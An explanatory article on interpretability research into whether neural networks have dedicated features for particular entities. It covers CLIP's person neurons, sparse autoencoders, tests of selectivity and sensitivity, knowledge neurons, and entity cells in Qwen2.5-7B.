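# Why some entities receive dedicated features in neural networks, and what that predicts

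## What does it mean for an entity to have its own feature?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have found units that respond to one particular person, place or thing and to little else. Such a unit is a dedicated feature of that entity. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions, and found a neuron for Donald Trump in every version they examined. Most entities have no dedicated feature, and neither do the vast majority of the people CLIP recognises. CLIP represents Mike Pence, for instance, by combining a weak response from the Trump neuron with the responses of other neurons.

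Trump has his own neuron and Pence does not, partly because Trump appeared more often in the training data. But this comparison depends on what counts as having a feature, and researchers use that phrase for different findings that are easy to confuse.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which may hold thousands of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, passes the sum through a simple function (one common choice replaces every negative number with zero), and outputs a single number, its activation. A neuron "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and every neuron has a separate activation for each token. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) describes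 a neuron in these models as having one set of weights that detects a pattern and a second set that writes something back into the model's running representation of the text, with the activation determining how strongly it writes.

A layer's activations at one token form a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed list of weights, one per neuron. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results measures how strongly the direction is present. A single neuron is the special case where all the weight is on that neuron. So a network can represent a property such as "this text is in French" along a direction that spans hundreds of neurons, even if none of them responds to French in particular. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, whether with a single neuron or with a direction across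 many.

Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one concept, but many are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, the error that one feature's activity adds to the reading of another. Training tends to produce superposition when features are rare.

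*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which one number carries two features. The network adds 1 when A is present and subtracts 1 when B is present. A decoder that interprets positive values as A and negative values as B is wrong only when both occur together. If each occurs independently on one token in a thousand, both occur on about one token in a million. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, though. Two features can be at right angles to each other and still be at 45 degrees to the two neurons that carry them. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the layer loses no information.

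### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie along directions that nobody has listed, researchers need a way to find them, and their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that they train on the activations of a finished model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

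The SAE takes in the list of activations *x* at one token. Its first half, the encoder, computes an activation for every unit in a large dictionary, which had up to 34 million units in this case. These units are the latents. Each latent takes a weighted sum of *x*, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero, so that nearly all of them stay silent on any given token. The second half, the decoder, holds a direction *dᵢ* for each latent *i*. It multiplies that direction by the latent's activation *fᵢ* and adds everything up into *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. Training adjusts both halves to make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible:

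‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *fᵢ* ‖*dᵢ*‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets their relative weight. In the SAEs for Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. SAEs are trained without labels, so researchers name a latent afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most. They named one of the 34 million latents "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" this way. Templeton and colleagues, like many others, call all latents "features". Shi and colleagues distinguish the two terms because showing that a latent matches a feature of the model takes further evidence.

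### A neuron, a direction or a latent

"The model has a feature for X" can mean that one of its neurons responds to X, that a direction in its activation space represents X, or that a dictionary later trained on its activations contains a latent for X.

A model can have a latent for something and use its direction without having a neuron for it, as Arabic script shows. Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic latent in a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Suppressing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, so the model uses the direction. But 27 neurons have appreciable weight in that direction, and the neuron whose activity tracks the latent best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone inspecting the neurons one by one would have missed Arabic. Most latents in Sonnet also lack an obvious matching neuron. For 82% of a random sample, Templeton and colleagues found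 no neuron in the preceding layers with a correlation above 0.3. It is debatable how low that threshold is. A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, reports a simulation with random activations in which correlations stayed below 0.02. By that standard, a correlation of 0.3 would be a poor match but far above chance.

A direction can also exist without a latent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%, although the data contained all of them.

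A latent may not correspond to any feature the network learned, which is a bigger problem for anyone browsing a dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with random weights. In many settings, the resulting latents scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as latents from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values, and the interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. An SAE can pick up structure in the text whether or not the network uses it, a possibility that Bricken and colleagues had already raised. These scores are averages, so they do not discredit any particular latent, but a clear label and convincing examples are not enough to show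 that the model has a feature.

A neuron for X is also a direction for X, though the converse need not hold. The SAE may still have no latent for X, since it may use its dictionary for other things, and later layers may not depend on the neuron. Both points apply to directions that researchers find with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a property chosen in advance. Shi and colleagues note that probes can detect a broad range of properties even in randomly initialised networks, so a successful probe does not show whether the network uses the property the probe detects.

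### Testing a candidate

A unit's selectivity for an entity is the share of its firings that occur when the entity is present. In the data of Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of all tokens and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script latent fires. That share is 25% among the latent's faintest activations and 98% among its strong ones.

Sensitivity is the share of the entity's occurrences on which the unit fires. A list of top examples can't measure it, because the list includes only text on which the unit fired. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected passages that activate a latent, had a language model write similar ones, and counted how often the latent fired on the new passages. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.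 Poorly matched passages do not explain these failures, since human judges found 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples. Most latents did well, but the test included only latents with at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens. A person who accounts for one token in a million appears about twice in that much text, so a latent that fired only for that person would not have been tested.

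A third test is invariance, meaning that the unit should respond to the entity in any form. Otherwise it may only be detecting a string of letters. Yona and colleagues found that the neuron they located for Barack Obama still ranked first for most misspellings and variants of the name. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also fires for pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text.

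Researchers intervene on the unit to test whether it affects the model's behavior, which the evidence so far does not show. In ablation, they suppress the unit and measure what the model can no longer do. Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of the Obama neuron by −3, which reverses its contribution rather than just silencing it. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996. The control is needed because a large enough disturbance will damage recall of anything. In injection, researchers set the activation artificially in a context where the entity is absent. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. However, the ability to steer a model along a direction does not establish that the model learned that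 direction as a unit. On a benchmark of targeted edits, the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

A candidate can pass some of these tests and fail others. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that some researchers call a unit monosemantic because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, others because it reliably detects a concept or plays a single causal role, and that a unit can meet one of these criteria but not another. A similar problem arose earlier with image networks. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) re-examined units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, that looked highly selective by two established measures. Even the most selective units had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both.

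### Rare entities and false alarms

Individual people are much rarer in text than Arabic script, so a unit that detects a person needs a much lower false-alarm rate for the same share of its firings to be correct. Suppose a person accounts for one token in 1,000,000, and a unit fires on 95% of those tokens and on one in 100,000 of all the others. In 100 million tokens, the unit fires on 95 of the person's 100 tokens and on about 1,000 others, so only about 9% of its firings concern the person. For 90% to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in ten million.

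The Arabic latent shows how demanding this is. Its 81% implies that it is roughly 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic token as on any other token. The imaginary unit's ratio is 95,000, nearly thirty times as high, yet only 9% of its firings concern the person. If it had the Arabic latent's ratio, only about one firing in 300 would concern the person.

Raising the threshold helps, because weak firings are usually the least selective, but each increase also discards some true hits. The AlexNet study objects to calling a unit an "object detector" when it catches 8% of its objects at a threshold that excludes every false alarm. The Golden Gate Bridge latent has a similar profile. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from the published graph that fewer than 10% of its activations are strong enough for the name to fit, and that the typical firing has nothing to do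 with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most influence on what the model does. This is a fair defence of the name if the latent is used to steer the model, but a poor one if it is used to set off an alarm whenever it fires.

### Knowing an entity that has no feature

A missing feature also doesn't necessarily mean that the network fails to represent an entity, because several shared features can identify it together. Templeton and colleagues note that if a dictionary had one latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state", the two would be enough to specify New York City without a latent dedicated to it. Sharing features is efficient because each one can help identify many entities. In principle, twenty yes-or-no properties can distinguish a million entities. Goh and colleagues used CLIP's neurons to build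 a classifier for the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It used only three neurons per category on average, and the right category was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time. Many of those neurons represented something broader than a single category, such as birds or dogs.

Sonnet can name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They suspect that larger SAEs would find more. But some boroughs may have no feature of their own, if the model represents them with combinations of other features. The count of latents is consistent with both explanations.

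Combinations also complicate the search for directions. The sum of the directions for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" is itself a direction, and it responds strongly to New York City and less to Los Angeles or Albany. A probe trained to detect New York City could learn that sum and perform well even though the network has no dedicated feature for the city.

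## Which people and things get their own neurons in image-and-text models?

CLIP has neurons that respond to recognisable people, characters and places, and researchers at OpenAI catalogued many of them by hand in 2021. Their catalogue remains the main evidence about neurons for people, because later studies of image-and-text models have mostly looked at objects and visual attributes.

### How CLIP learns to match pictures with captions

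CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained them together on batches of captioned images. For every image *i* and every caption *j* in a batch, a score *sᵢⱼ* measures how well the two lists agree. The loss for image *i* is

−log( exp(*sᵢᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sᵢⱼ*) )

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true caption out of all the captions in the batch. Training therefore raises the score of the true pair and lowers the scores of the false ones. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way.

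Suppose four photographs in a batch show men in suits at microphones, and each caption says little beyond the man's name. A model that recognises suits and microphones but can't tell the men apart will pick the right caption one time in four, for a loss of about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 4). Learning to recognise the men can bring that loss close to zero. This helps only when one of them appears, so the total gain over training grows with how often they appear.

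Goh and colleagues make a similar argument from how people write captions. Someone captioning a photograph from a stadium has to know the sport and perhaps the players. Pictures of politicians and celebrities speaking are among the most popular on the internet, and they are hard to caption without knowing who is talking.

### The catalogue

The catalogue covers the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network, in four versions of the model. For each neuron, the researchers looked at the images that activated it most, artificial images optimised to activate it, and the English words that activated it when shown to the model as pictures. They grouped similar neurons into families. Some families cover people, geographical regions, emotions, religions, holidays, brands and fictional universes. Others cover art styles, colours, periods of time, or the number of times an object appears in an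 image.

They also classified a sample of 50 neurons from the layer. They judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and could not interpret the other 6%. Some of the polysemantic neurons responded to subjects that seemed related, such as one that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

The layer has too few neurons for most of the people CLIP recognises to have one each. In the mid-sized version, the 64 neurons whose top five words were all explicitly geographical made up 2.5% of the layer, which implies about 2,560 neurons in total. Together, these have to represent everything that a picture on the internet might show.

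The people and characters with their own neurons in CLIP include Adolf Hitler, Jesus Christ, Lady Gaga, Barack Obama and Spider-Man. The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of the character in costume, comics and drawings, real spiders, and a picture of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues contrast it with a person detector from Inception v1, an earlier image classifier, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text. They were struck by how much CLIP's neurons resemble cells that neuroscientists had recorded in the human brain, such as one for the actress Halle Berry. They found no counterpart in CLIP to the equally famous Jennifer Aniston cell, but its neuron for the television series "Friends" responds to her.

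### The Trump neuron

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines Donald Trump's neuron most closely. About 650 images, drawn from equal steps across the neuron's range of activation, were sorted by hand into categories. Activation has no natural unit, so the paper measures it in standard deviations from zero. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images related to Trump, including photographs, caricatures and effigies. The neuron also responds to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats.

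That figure measures the neuron's selectivity at its strongest activations. As with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the share across all the neuron's firings would be much lower. The figure also doesn't measure sensitivity. Pictures of Trump that failed to activate the neuron would have activations near zero, where they would be lost among the huge number of unrelated images.

In a second experiment, the researchers chose images by person rather than by how strongly they activated the neuron. They searched for photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone, which kept the setting roughly constant, and compared the median activation for each person. Trump's was the highest. Photographs of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had both worked closely with Trump, activated the neuron more weakly. In general, the response matched the researchers' informal sense of how closely each person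 was associated with him, though they did not collect independent ratings of association. Ten images from a search for "black rights" and ten from a search for "gay rights" reliably produced negative activations of about −3 to −6 standard deviations.

Even the clearest person neuron in CLIP carries information about many people. Goh and colleagues describe it as responding to a range of associated things, and most strongly to the person. For this reason they resist comparing it to a "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical cell that responds to only one person, and prefer to think of it as the visual version of a topic.

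### Who gets a neuron

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports that which people get a neuron is partly chance, but seems to correlate with how prevalent a person is in the data and how intensely people react to them. Donald Trump was the only person found to have a neuron in every model examined. The training data dated from 2019, and the paper suggests that data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well. Some neurons in the models examined respond weakly to Clinton but more strongly to something else.

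This is an informed impression. Goh and colleagues did not compare name counts with a list of neurons, and nobody trained a CLIP model on 2016 data to test the guess about Clinton. Intensity is also hard to separate from prevalence, since people who provoke strong reactions tend to appear in more pictures. Intensity may still matter separately, because if a person's presence changes what others write under a picture, whatever else it shows, recognising that person helps to predict the caption even when the caption omits the name.

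It is also unclear how much chance affects which neurons appear. The models differed in size and design, so a neuron found in one but not another could result from those differences or from the random numbers used to start training. Separating these causes would require training several copies of one design on the same data from different random starting points.

Places give the best evidence that prevalence alone doesn't determine which entities get their own neurons. Every model had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom, even though it is a common subject in English captions. In those models, a neuron for Europe seemed to cover the country. Goh and colleagues suggest that the outcome varies more when an entity fits into a natural larger category. Australia is both a country and a continent, so it has no such category. Africa fits this pattern, since some models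 had a single neuron for it and others had separate neurons for its regions.

A model can also represent something in detail without a dedicated neuron for it. When OpenAI announced the catalogue, it reported that CLIP could often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood. The researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron but found none. They also could not break the city down into neurons for "California" and "city", and concluded that the information probably lies along a direction or in some more complicated structure.

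Emotions break down more neatly into combinations of neurons. CLIP has dozens of emotion neurons, far fewer than English has words for emotions. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP represents jealousy roughly as "success" plus "grumpy", and boredom as "relaxed" plus "grumpy". When they artificially raised the activation of the leading neuron in each sum on a blank image, the score for the corresponding emotion word rose.

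### Does pairing pictures with text create these neurons?

Goh and colleagues lean towards the view that captions cause a network to form a neuron for Spider-Man, rather than only teaching an existing Spider-Man neuron to respond to the word as well as the costume. Language models generally learn abstract topics from text alone. When training pushes an image network to match a text network, either the text network loses those topics or the image network develops visual equivalents of them. They call the second outcome "inverse grounding", because researchers usually hope that pictures will ground language in the world, whereas here language makes vision more abstract.

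According to *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), Ghiasi and colleagues found in 2022 that some CLIP features respond to ideas such as death or music across images that do not look alike. The captions of such images share words, which may explain why CLIP groups them when their appearance gives little basis for doing so.

The comparison with Inception is weaker evidence than it looks, because Inception was trained to sort photographs into object categories, not to identify people. Goh and colleagues presume that facial recognition systems, which are trained to tell people apart, also contain person neurons. They consider CLIP's person neurons unusual because these also respond to drawings, written names and associates. They also examined an earlier version of CLIP that learned to predict captions word by word instead of matching them to images, and found much the same features.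 The contrastive loss is therefore probably not essential, but both versions learned from captions, so comparing them doesn't show whether captions are essential.

A better comparison would set CLIP against a network trained on images without text. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs on CLIP and on DINOv2, a vision model that learns without labels or captions, and measured how well the latents matched concepts that people had marked in photographs. The results were largely similar for everyday objects. For bird attributes, DINOv2's best scores were slightly higher than CLIP's with two SAE designs and lower with the other two. The models also differed in size, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that a network doesn't need captions to learn features for things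 it can distinguish by appearance. Names are different, because the pixels of a face don't show that it belongs with a particular word, political slogan or vice-president.

Many newer systems combine the two kinds of data in the opposite order. Their builders take a language model already trained on text and attach an image encoder, whose output enters the model alongside the words. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) ranked neurons in two such systems, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, by how much each contributed to a noun in the caption the model was writing. They found neurons selective for particular concepts, often several for the same concept. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes neurons that respond mainly to images, neurons that respond mainly to text, and some that respond to both,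 including one for doughnuts. The doughnut neuron may well have existed before the model was given any images, in which case training on images paired with text only connected pictures to it.

Neurons that respond to the same concept in both images and text may be the exception. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) examined the first 5,000 latents of an SAE trained on LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA. It classed 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and only 132 as both. To count as both, a latent needed similar descriptions from its top images and its top texts. A looser similarity threshold raises the count to 223, and a stricter one lowers it to 23.

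The split is sharper still in CLIP. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the final outputs of CLIP and three similar models, where images and captions share one space. Almost all of the latents fired for images only or for captions only. The Spider-Man neuron is consistent with this, because it belongs to the image network and responds to the word "spider" only as part of a picture. The SAE itself also contributes to the split, because it keeps only the strongest latents for each input, and images and captions occupy different regions of the space. A direction that is almost neutral between the two can therefore be kept regularly for one and hardly ever for the other. Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that image latents often had close partners among the caption latents, which pointed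 in similar directions and were active on matching images and captions.

CLIP's response to writing inside pictures can make it misclassify them. Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "pizza" eight times on a photograph of a chihuahua, and a classifier built on CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%. Across 1,000 test images, writing "trash" over less than 8% of the picture made "waste container" the top answer 95.4% of the time. A person neuron used to find pictures of that person is likely to respond to the written name as well.

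### Counting how often a concept appears

If pairing matters, the relevant frequency may be the number of examples in which a concept appears in both the image and the caption. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted these examples for 4,029 concepts in five large training datasets. They searched the captions for each concept, used an automatic tagger to find it in the images, and counted the examples where both methods found it. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

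Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

performance ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀(frequency)

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore gives about the same improvement, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The pattern held for a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the tests, and for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

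Udandarao and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for headshots of 360 public figures named in its training captions. Six participants compared the results with reference photographs and judged whether they showed the right person. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of the number of captions that named the person.

This study measured performance and did not look for dedicated neurons. A model's score on recognising Mike Pence can rise because he gained his own neuron or because the model refined a combination of shared ones. The results make it plausible that people who appear more often are better candidates for a dedicated neuron, but they can't show how often someone must appear to get one, or whether any such threshold exists.

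These results also do not settle the question about pairing, because counts from images alone and counts from captions alone gave the same straight-line trend as the matched counts. A test of pairing would need concepts that are equally common in images and equally common in captions, but that differ in how often they appear in both an image and its caption. Such concepts may exist, because the share of image-caption pairs with no concept in common ranged from 5% in one dataset to 36% in another.

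Frequency does not perfectly predict even performance. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared real photographs with images that four generators produced from the same captions. The generated images strongly under-represented some ordinary things, such as bird feeders and DVD discs.

### Rare attributes without a latent

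Klotz and colleagues came closer to testing whether rare things lack features. They used bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape or belly colour. For each attribute, they looked for the latent, or small group of latents, whose firing best matched the labels. They scored each match with F₁, which combines selectivity *P* and sensitivity *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are high.

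The search worked for cone-shaped bills and brown upperparts, where the four images that most activated each matched latent all had the right attribute. For purple underparts, none did. According to Klotz and colleagues, the SAE had too little to learn from because very few of the photographs show a bird with purple underparts.

Purple underparts are rare in the photographs used to train the SAE, but they could be reasonably common in CLIP's own training data, which is a different collection. The dictionary in this example also had only 256 latents, fewer than the number of attributes, so some attributes could not have a latent of their own. CLIP's activations contain information that the latents miss. Probes trained on the same activations matched the labels much better on average than any of the SAEs did, although that average does not show how well a probe would do on purple underparts.

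Other failures came from things that occur together. The top four images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" were tennis scenes, and one of them showed no ball. The latents for orange upperparts responded to orange birds generally, including some that were orange underneath. A researcher who saw only the labels would think these features more specific than they are.

The same caution applies to scores meant to measure how specific a latent is. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained an SAE on Qwen2.5-VL, another language model with an image encoder. In one layer, its latents scored 0.869 for monosemanticity on text but only 0.492 on images. They conclude that single-concept latents are harder to learn for vision. They may be right, but when Klotz and colleagues tested the same kind of score on image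 models, it barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or from random activations.

Whether an SAE learns a latent for a rare concept can also depend on chance. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same activations from SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, changing only the random starting point. Each had 4,096 latents, of which the 512 most active accounted for about 99% of all activation. Those 512 were nearly the same in every run, with an average similarity of 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Across the full dictionaries, the similarity was only 0.16. The stable latents represented things like "red" or "two women", while some of the unstable ones represented coherent but rare concepts such as yaks.

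## Do language models have single neurons for single entities?

Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B seems to have single neurons for many famous people and places. Yona and colleagues searched it for neurons tied to 200 popular entities. For 131 of them, they found a neuron, which they call an entity cell, that could be reversed to badly damage the model's recall of that entity while the model still wrote fluently. The same search was much less successful in models from other developers, and some of the neurons in Qwen may be tied to a word rather than an entity.

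### Neurons for words and neurons for facts

The evidence that language models have neurons for single words is stronger. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which neurons fired on more than 5 million tokens of text in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a token detector if a set of at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firings, and if it fired on at least 95% of the occurrences of each token in the set. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, most of which covered variants of one word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". The first criterion measures selectivity and the second measures sensitivity. No person neuron described so far is known to meet both.

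The token detectors are in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have enough neurons to dedicate some to single tokens because those layers mostly handle shallow patterns such as words, which are limited in number. Later layers handle finer meanings, which far outnumber the available neurons. Other early-layer neurons detect n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. A name is also such a sequence, so a neuron that fires for "Barack Obama" might be an n-gram detector unrelated to what the model knows about Obama.

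Earlier research looked for neurons that hold facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT, a model that fills in blanks, sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They raised each neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of "Dublin". They kept the neurons that mattered across several phrasings of the same fact, about four per fact on average. That number is partly a result of the method, because they adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

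Knowledge neurons differ from entity cells because they carry information about the relation as well as the entity. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared only 0.09. Most knowledge neurons are in BERT's top layers, whereas Qwen's entity cells are near the bottom. One likely reason for this difference in depth is that Dai and colleagues measured activations at the blank, where the model produces its answer, and Yona and colleagues measured them at the entity's name.

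An answer can become less probable and still be the model's first choice. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons changed the model's answer between 2% and 48% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They also applied the method to grammar and found a neuron in BERT for the plural words "these" and "those". Suppressing it made "scattered" less likely too, a word that usually precedes a plural noun but can precede a singular one. They conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words occur together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge. The same doubt applies to entity cells. The Obama neuron might represent Obama's identity, or only make words that often appear near his name more likely.

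### Finding the candidates

The 200 entities come from PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works. They are 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 other entries, many of them films. Yona and colleagues put each name into templates such as "The role of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every neuron at the last token of the name. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with nearly 19,000 neurons in each, so each entity had more than half a million candidate neurons.

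Some neurons have much larger activations than others on any text. To make them comparable, the researchers measured each neuron's mean activation *μ* and standard deviation *σ* on 399 generic prompts, and converted each activation *a* to *z* = (*a* − *μ*)/*σ*. They then gave every neuron a stability score for the entity:

*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

Suppose that on four prompts about one entity, neuron A has *z* values of 7, 9, 7 and 9, and neuron B has 4, 20, 4 and 20. Neuron A has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 64. Neuron B has a higher mean of 12, but its standard deviation is 8, so it scores only 18. Its response varies too much with the question about the entity. The neuron with the highest score is chosen as the entity's candidate. Because the formula squares the mean, a neuron that stays far below its usual activation can also have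 the highest score.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six layers (0 to 5). Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the model identifies early which entity a name refers to. But the score probably favours early layers. Representations of the name in those layers contain little information from the words before it, so activations vary less between prompts, and low variation raises the score. Later layers could contain entity neurons that this method ranks lower.

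The score is also unreliable when it is computed from few prompts. The templates cover 100 attributes, but the paper reports using only two prompts per entity, both to find the neurons and to test them, and acknowledges that this can make the results for individual entities unstable. For example, a neuron with *z* values of 2.00 and 2.02 has a mean of 2.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. It scores 404, over six times neuron A's score, although it responds only weakly to the entity. Among half a million neurons, some will have two values this close by chance.

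Chance can't explain most of the candidates, though. When Yona and colleagues repeated the search on a version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities had the same top neuron as before. Accidental matches would rarely persist after the model's weights changed.

### Reversing and injecting a cell

Reversing the Obama neuron removed most of the model's recall about Obama and barely affected its recall about Trump. The researchers scored recall on a scale where 1 is the model's normal performance and the bottom is its performance with unfamiliar names in place of Obama's. Each of the 131 neurons that passed the test had a substantial effect of this kind.

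Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall, but the test doesn't establish that. The reversal could override what other neurons contribute about Obama, even if those neurons would have been enough with this one inactive. Setting the activation to zero is a more direct test of whether the model needs the neuron.

In the reverse test, called injection, the researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the model's activations at the placeholder to the average over many entities, to represent a generic entity. Then they moved the single neuron towards its value for Obama. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

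With the real names in place, Qwen answered 109 of 262 questions correctly by this measure, and the injection results cover those 109. Injecting the right neuron gave a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the average alone and 1.8% for a different entity's neuron. Using several neurons per entity instead of one increased the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42 out of 79.

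The researchers used the best of nine injection strengths for each entity, and they warn that this may inflate the result. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If each setting had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed about 15% of the time. The largest strength also moved the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the real name does. Success at that strength shows that the neuron's output can point the model to Obama, but not that the model relies mainly on this neuron when it reads the name in ordinary text.

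These effects are much larger than those of the knowledge-neuron edits, but the objection of Niu and colleagues still partly applies. A neuron that made "Michelle", "Hawaii" and "Democratic" more likely regardless of the question would put the right word among the top five for several questions about Obama. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can pick up this kind of word association and that their questions cover few relations.

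An influential neuron for an entity may identify the entity without holding the facts about it. For example, an early neuron could identify Obama, and later layers could then retrieve the facts about him in a more distributed way. This would fit with Shone and Dunlap's finding in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that models recall facts through several readable paths.

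### The entity or its last word

The list of neurons for Qwen2.5-7B has the same neuron for both entities in each of three pairs: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the activations at that word.

The Madrid neuron passed the ablation test for both the city and the club, so it is not dedicated to either. An unrelated control such as Trump can't reveal this kind of overlap. A better control for Madrid would be another entity with "Madrid" in its name.

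Many of the other entries are titles that are also ordinary words, such as "Cars", "Frozen", "Seven" and "Up". A prompt like "The role of Cars" doesn't make clear that "Cars" is a film. The neurons for all four titles passed the ablation test, but a neuron for the word "cars" would pass too, since reversing it would also disrupt answers to questions about the film. The group that contains these titles had a pass rate of 70% (45 of 64), slightly higher than the rate for places and well above the rate for people.

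Other results count against the simple explanation that each neuron detects a single token, such as the last word of a name. Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, though both names end in the same word. "FBI" and the agency's full name lead to the same neuron despite having no words in common. Versions of "Paris" in several scripts also share a neuron.

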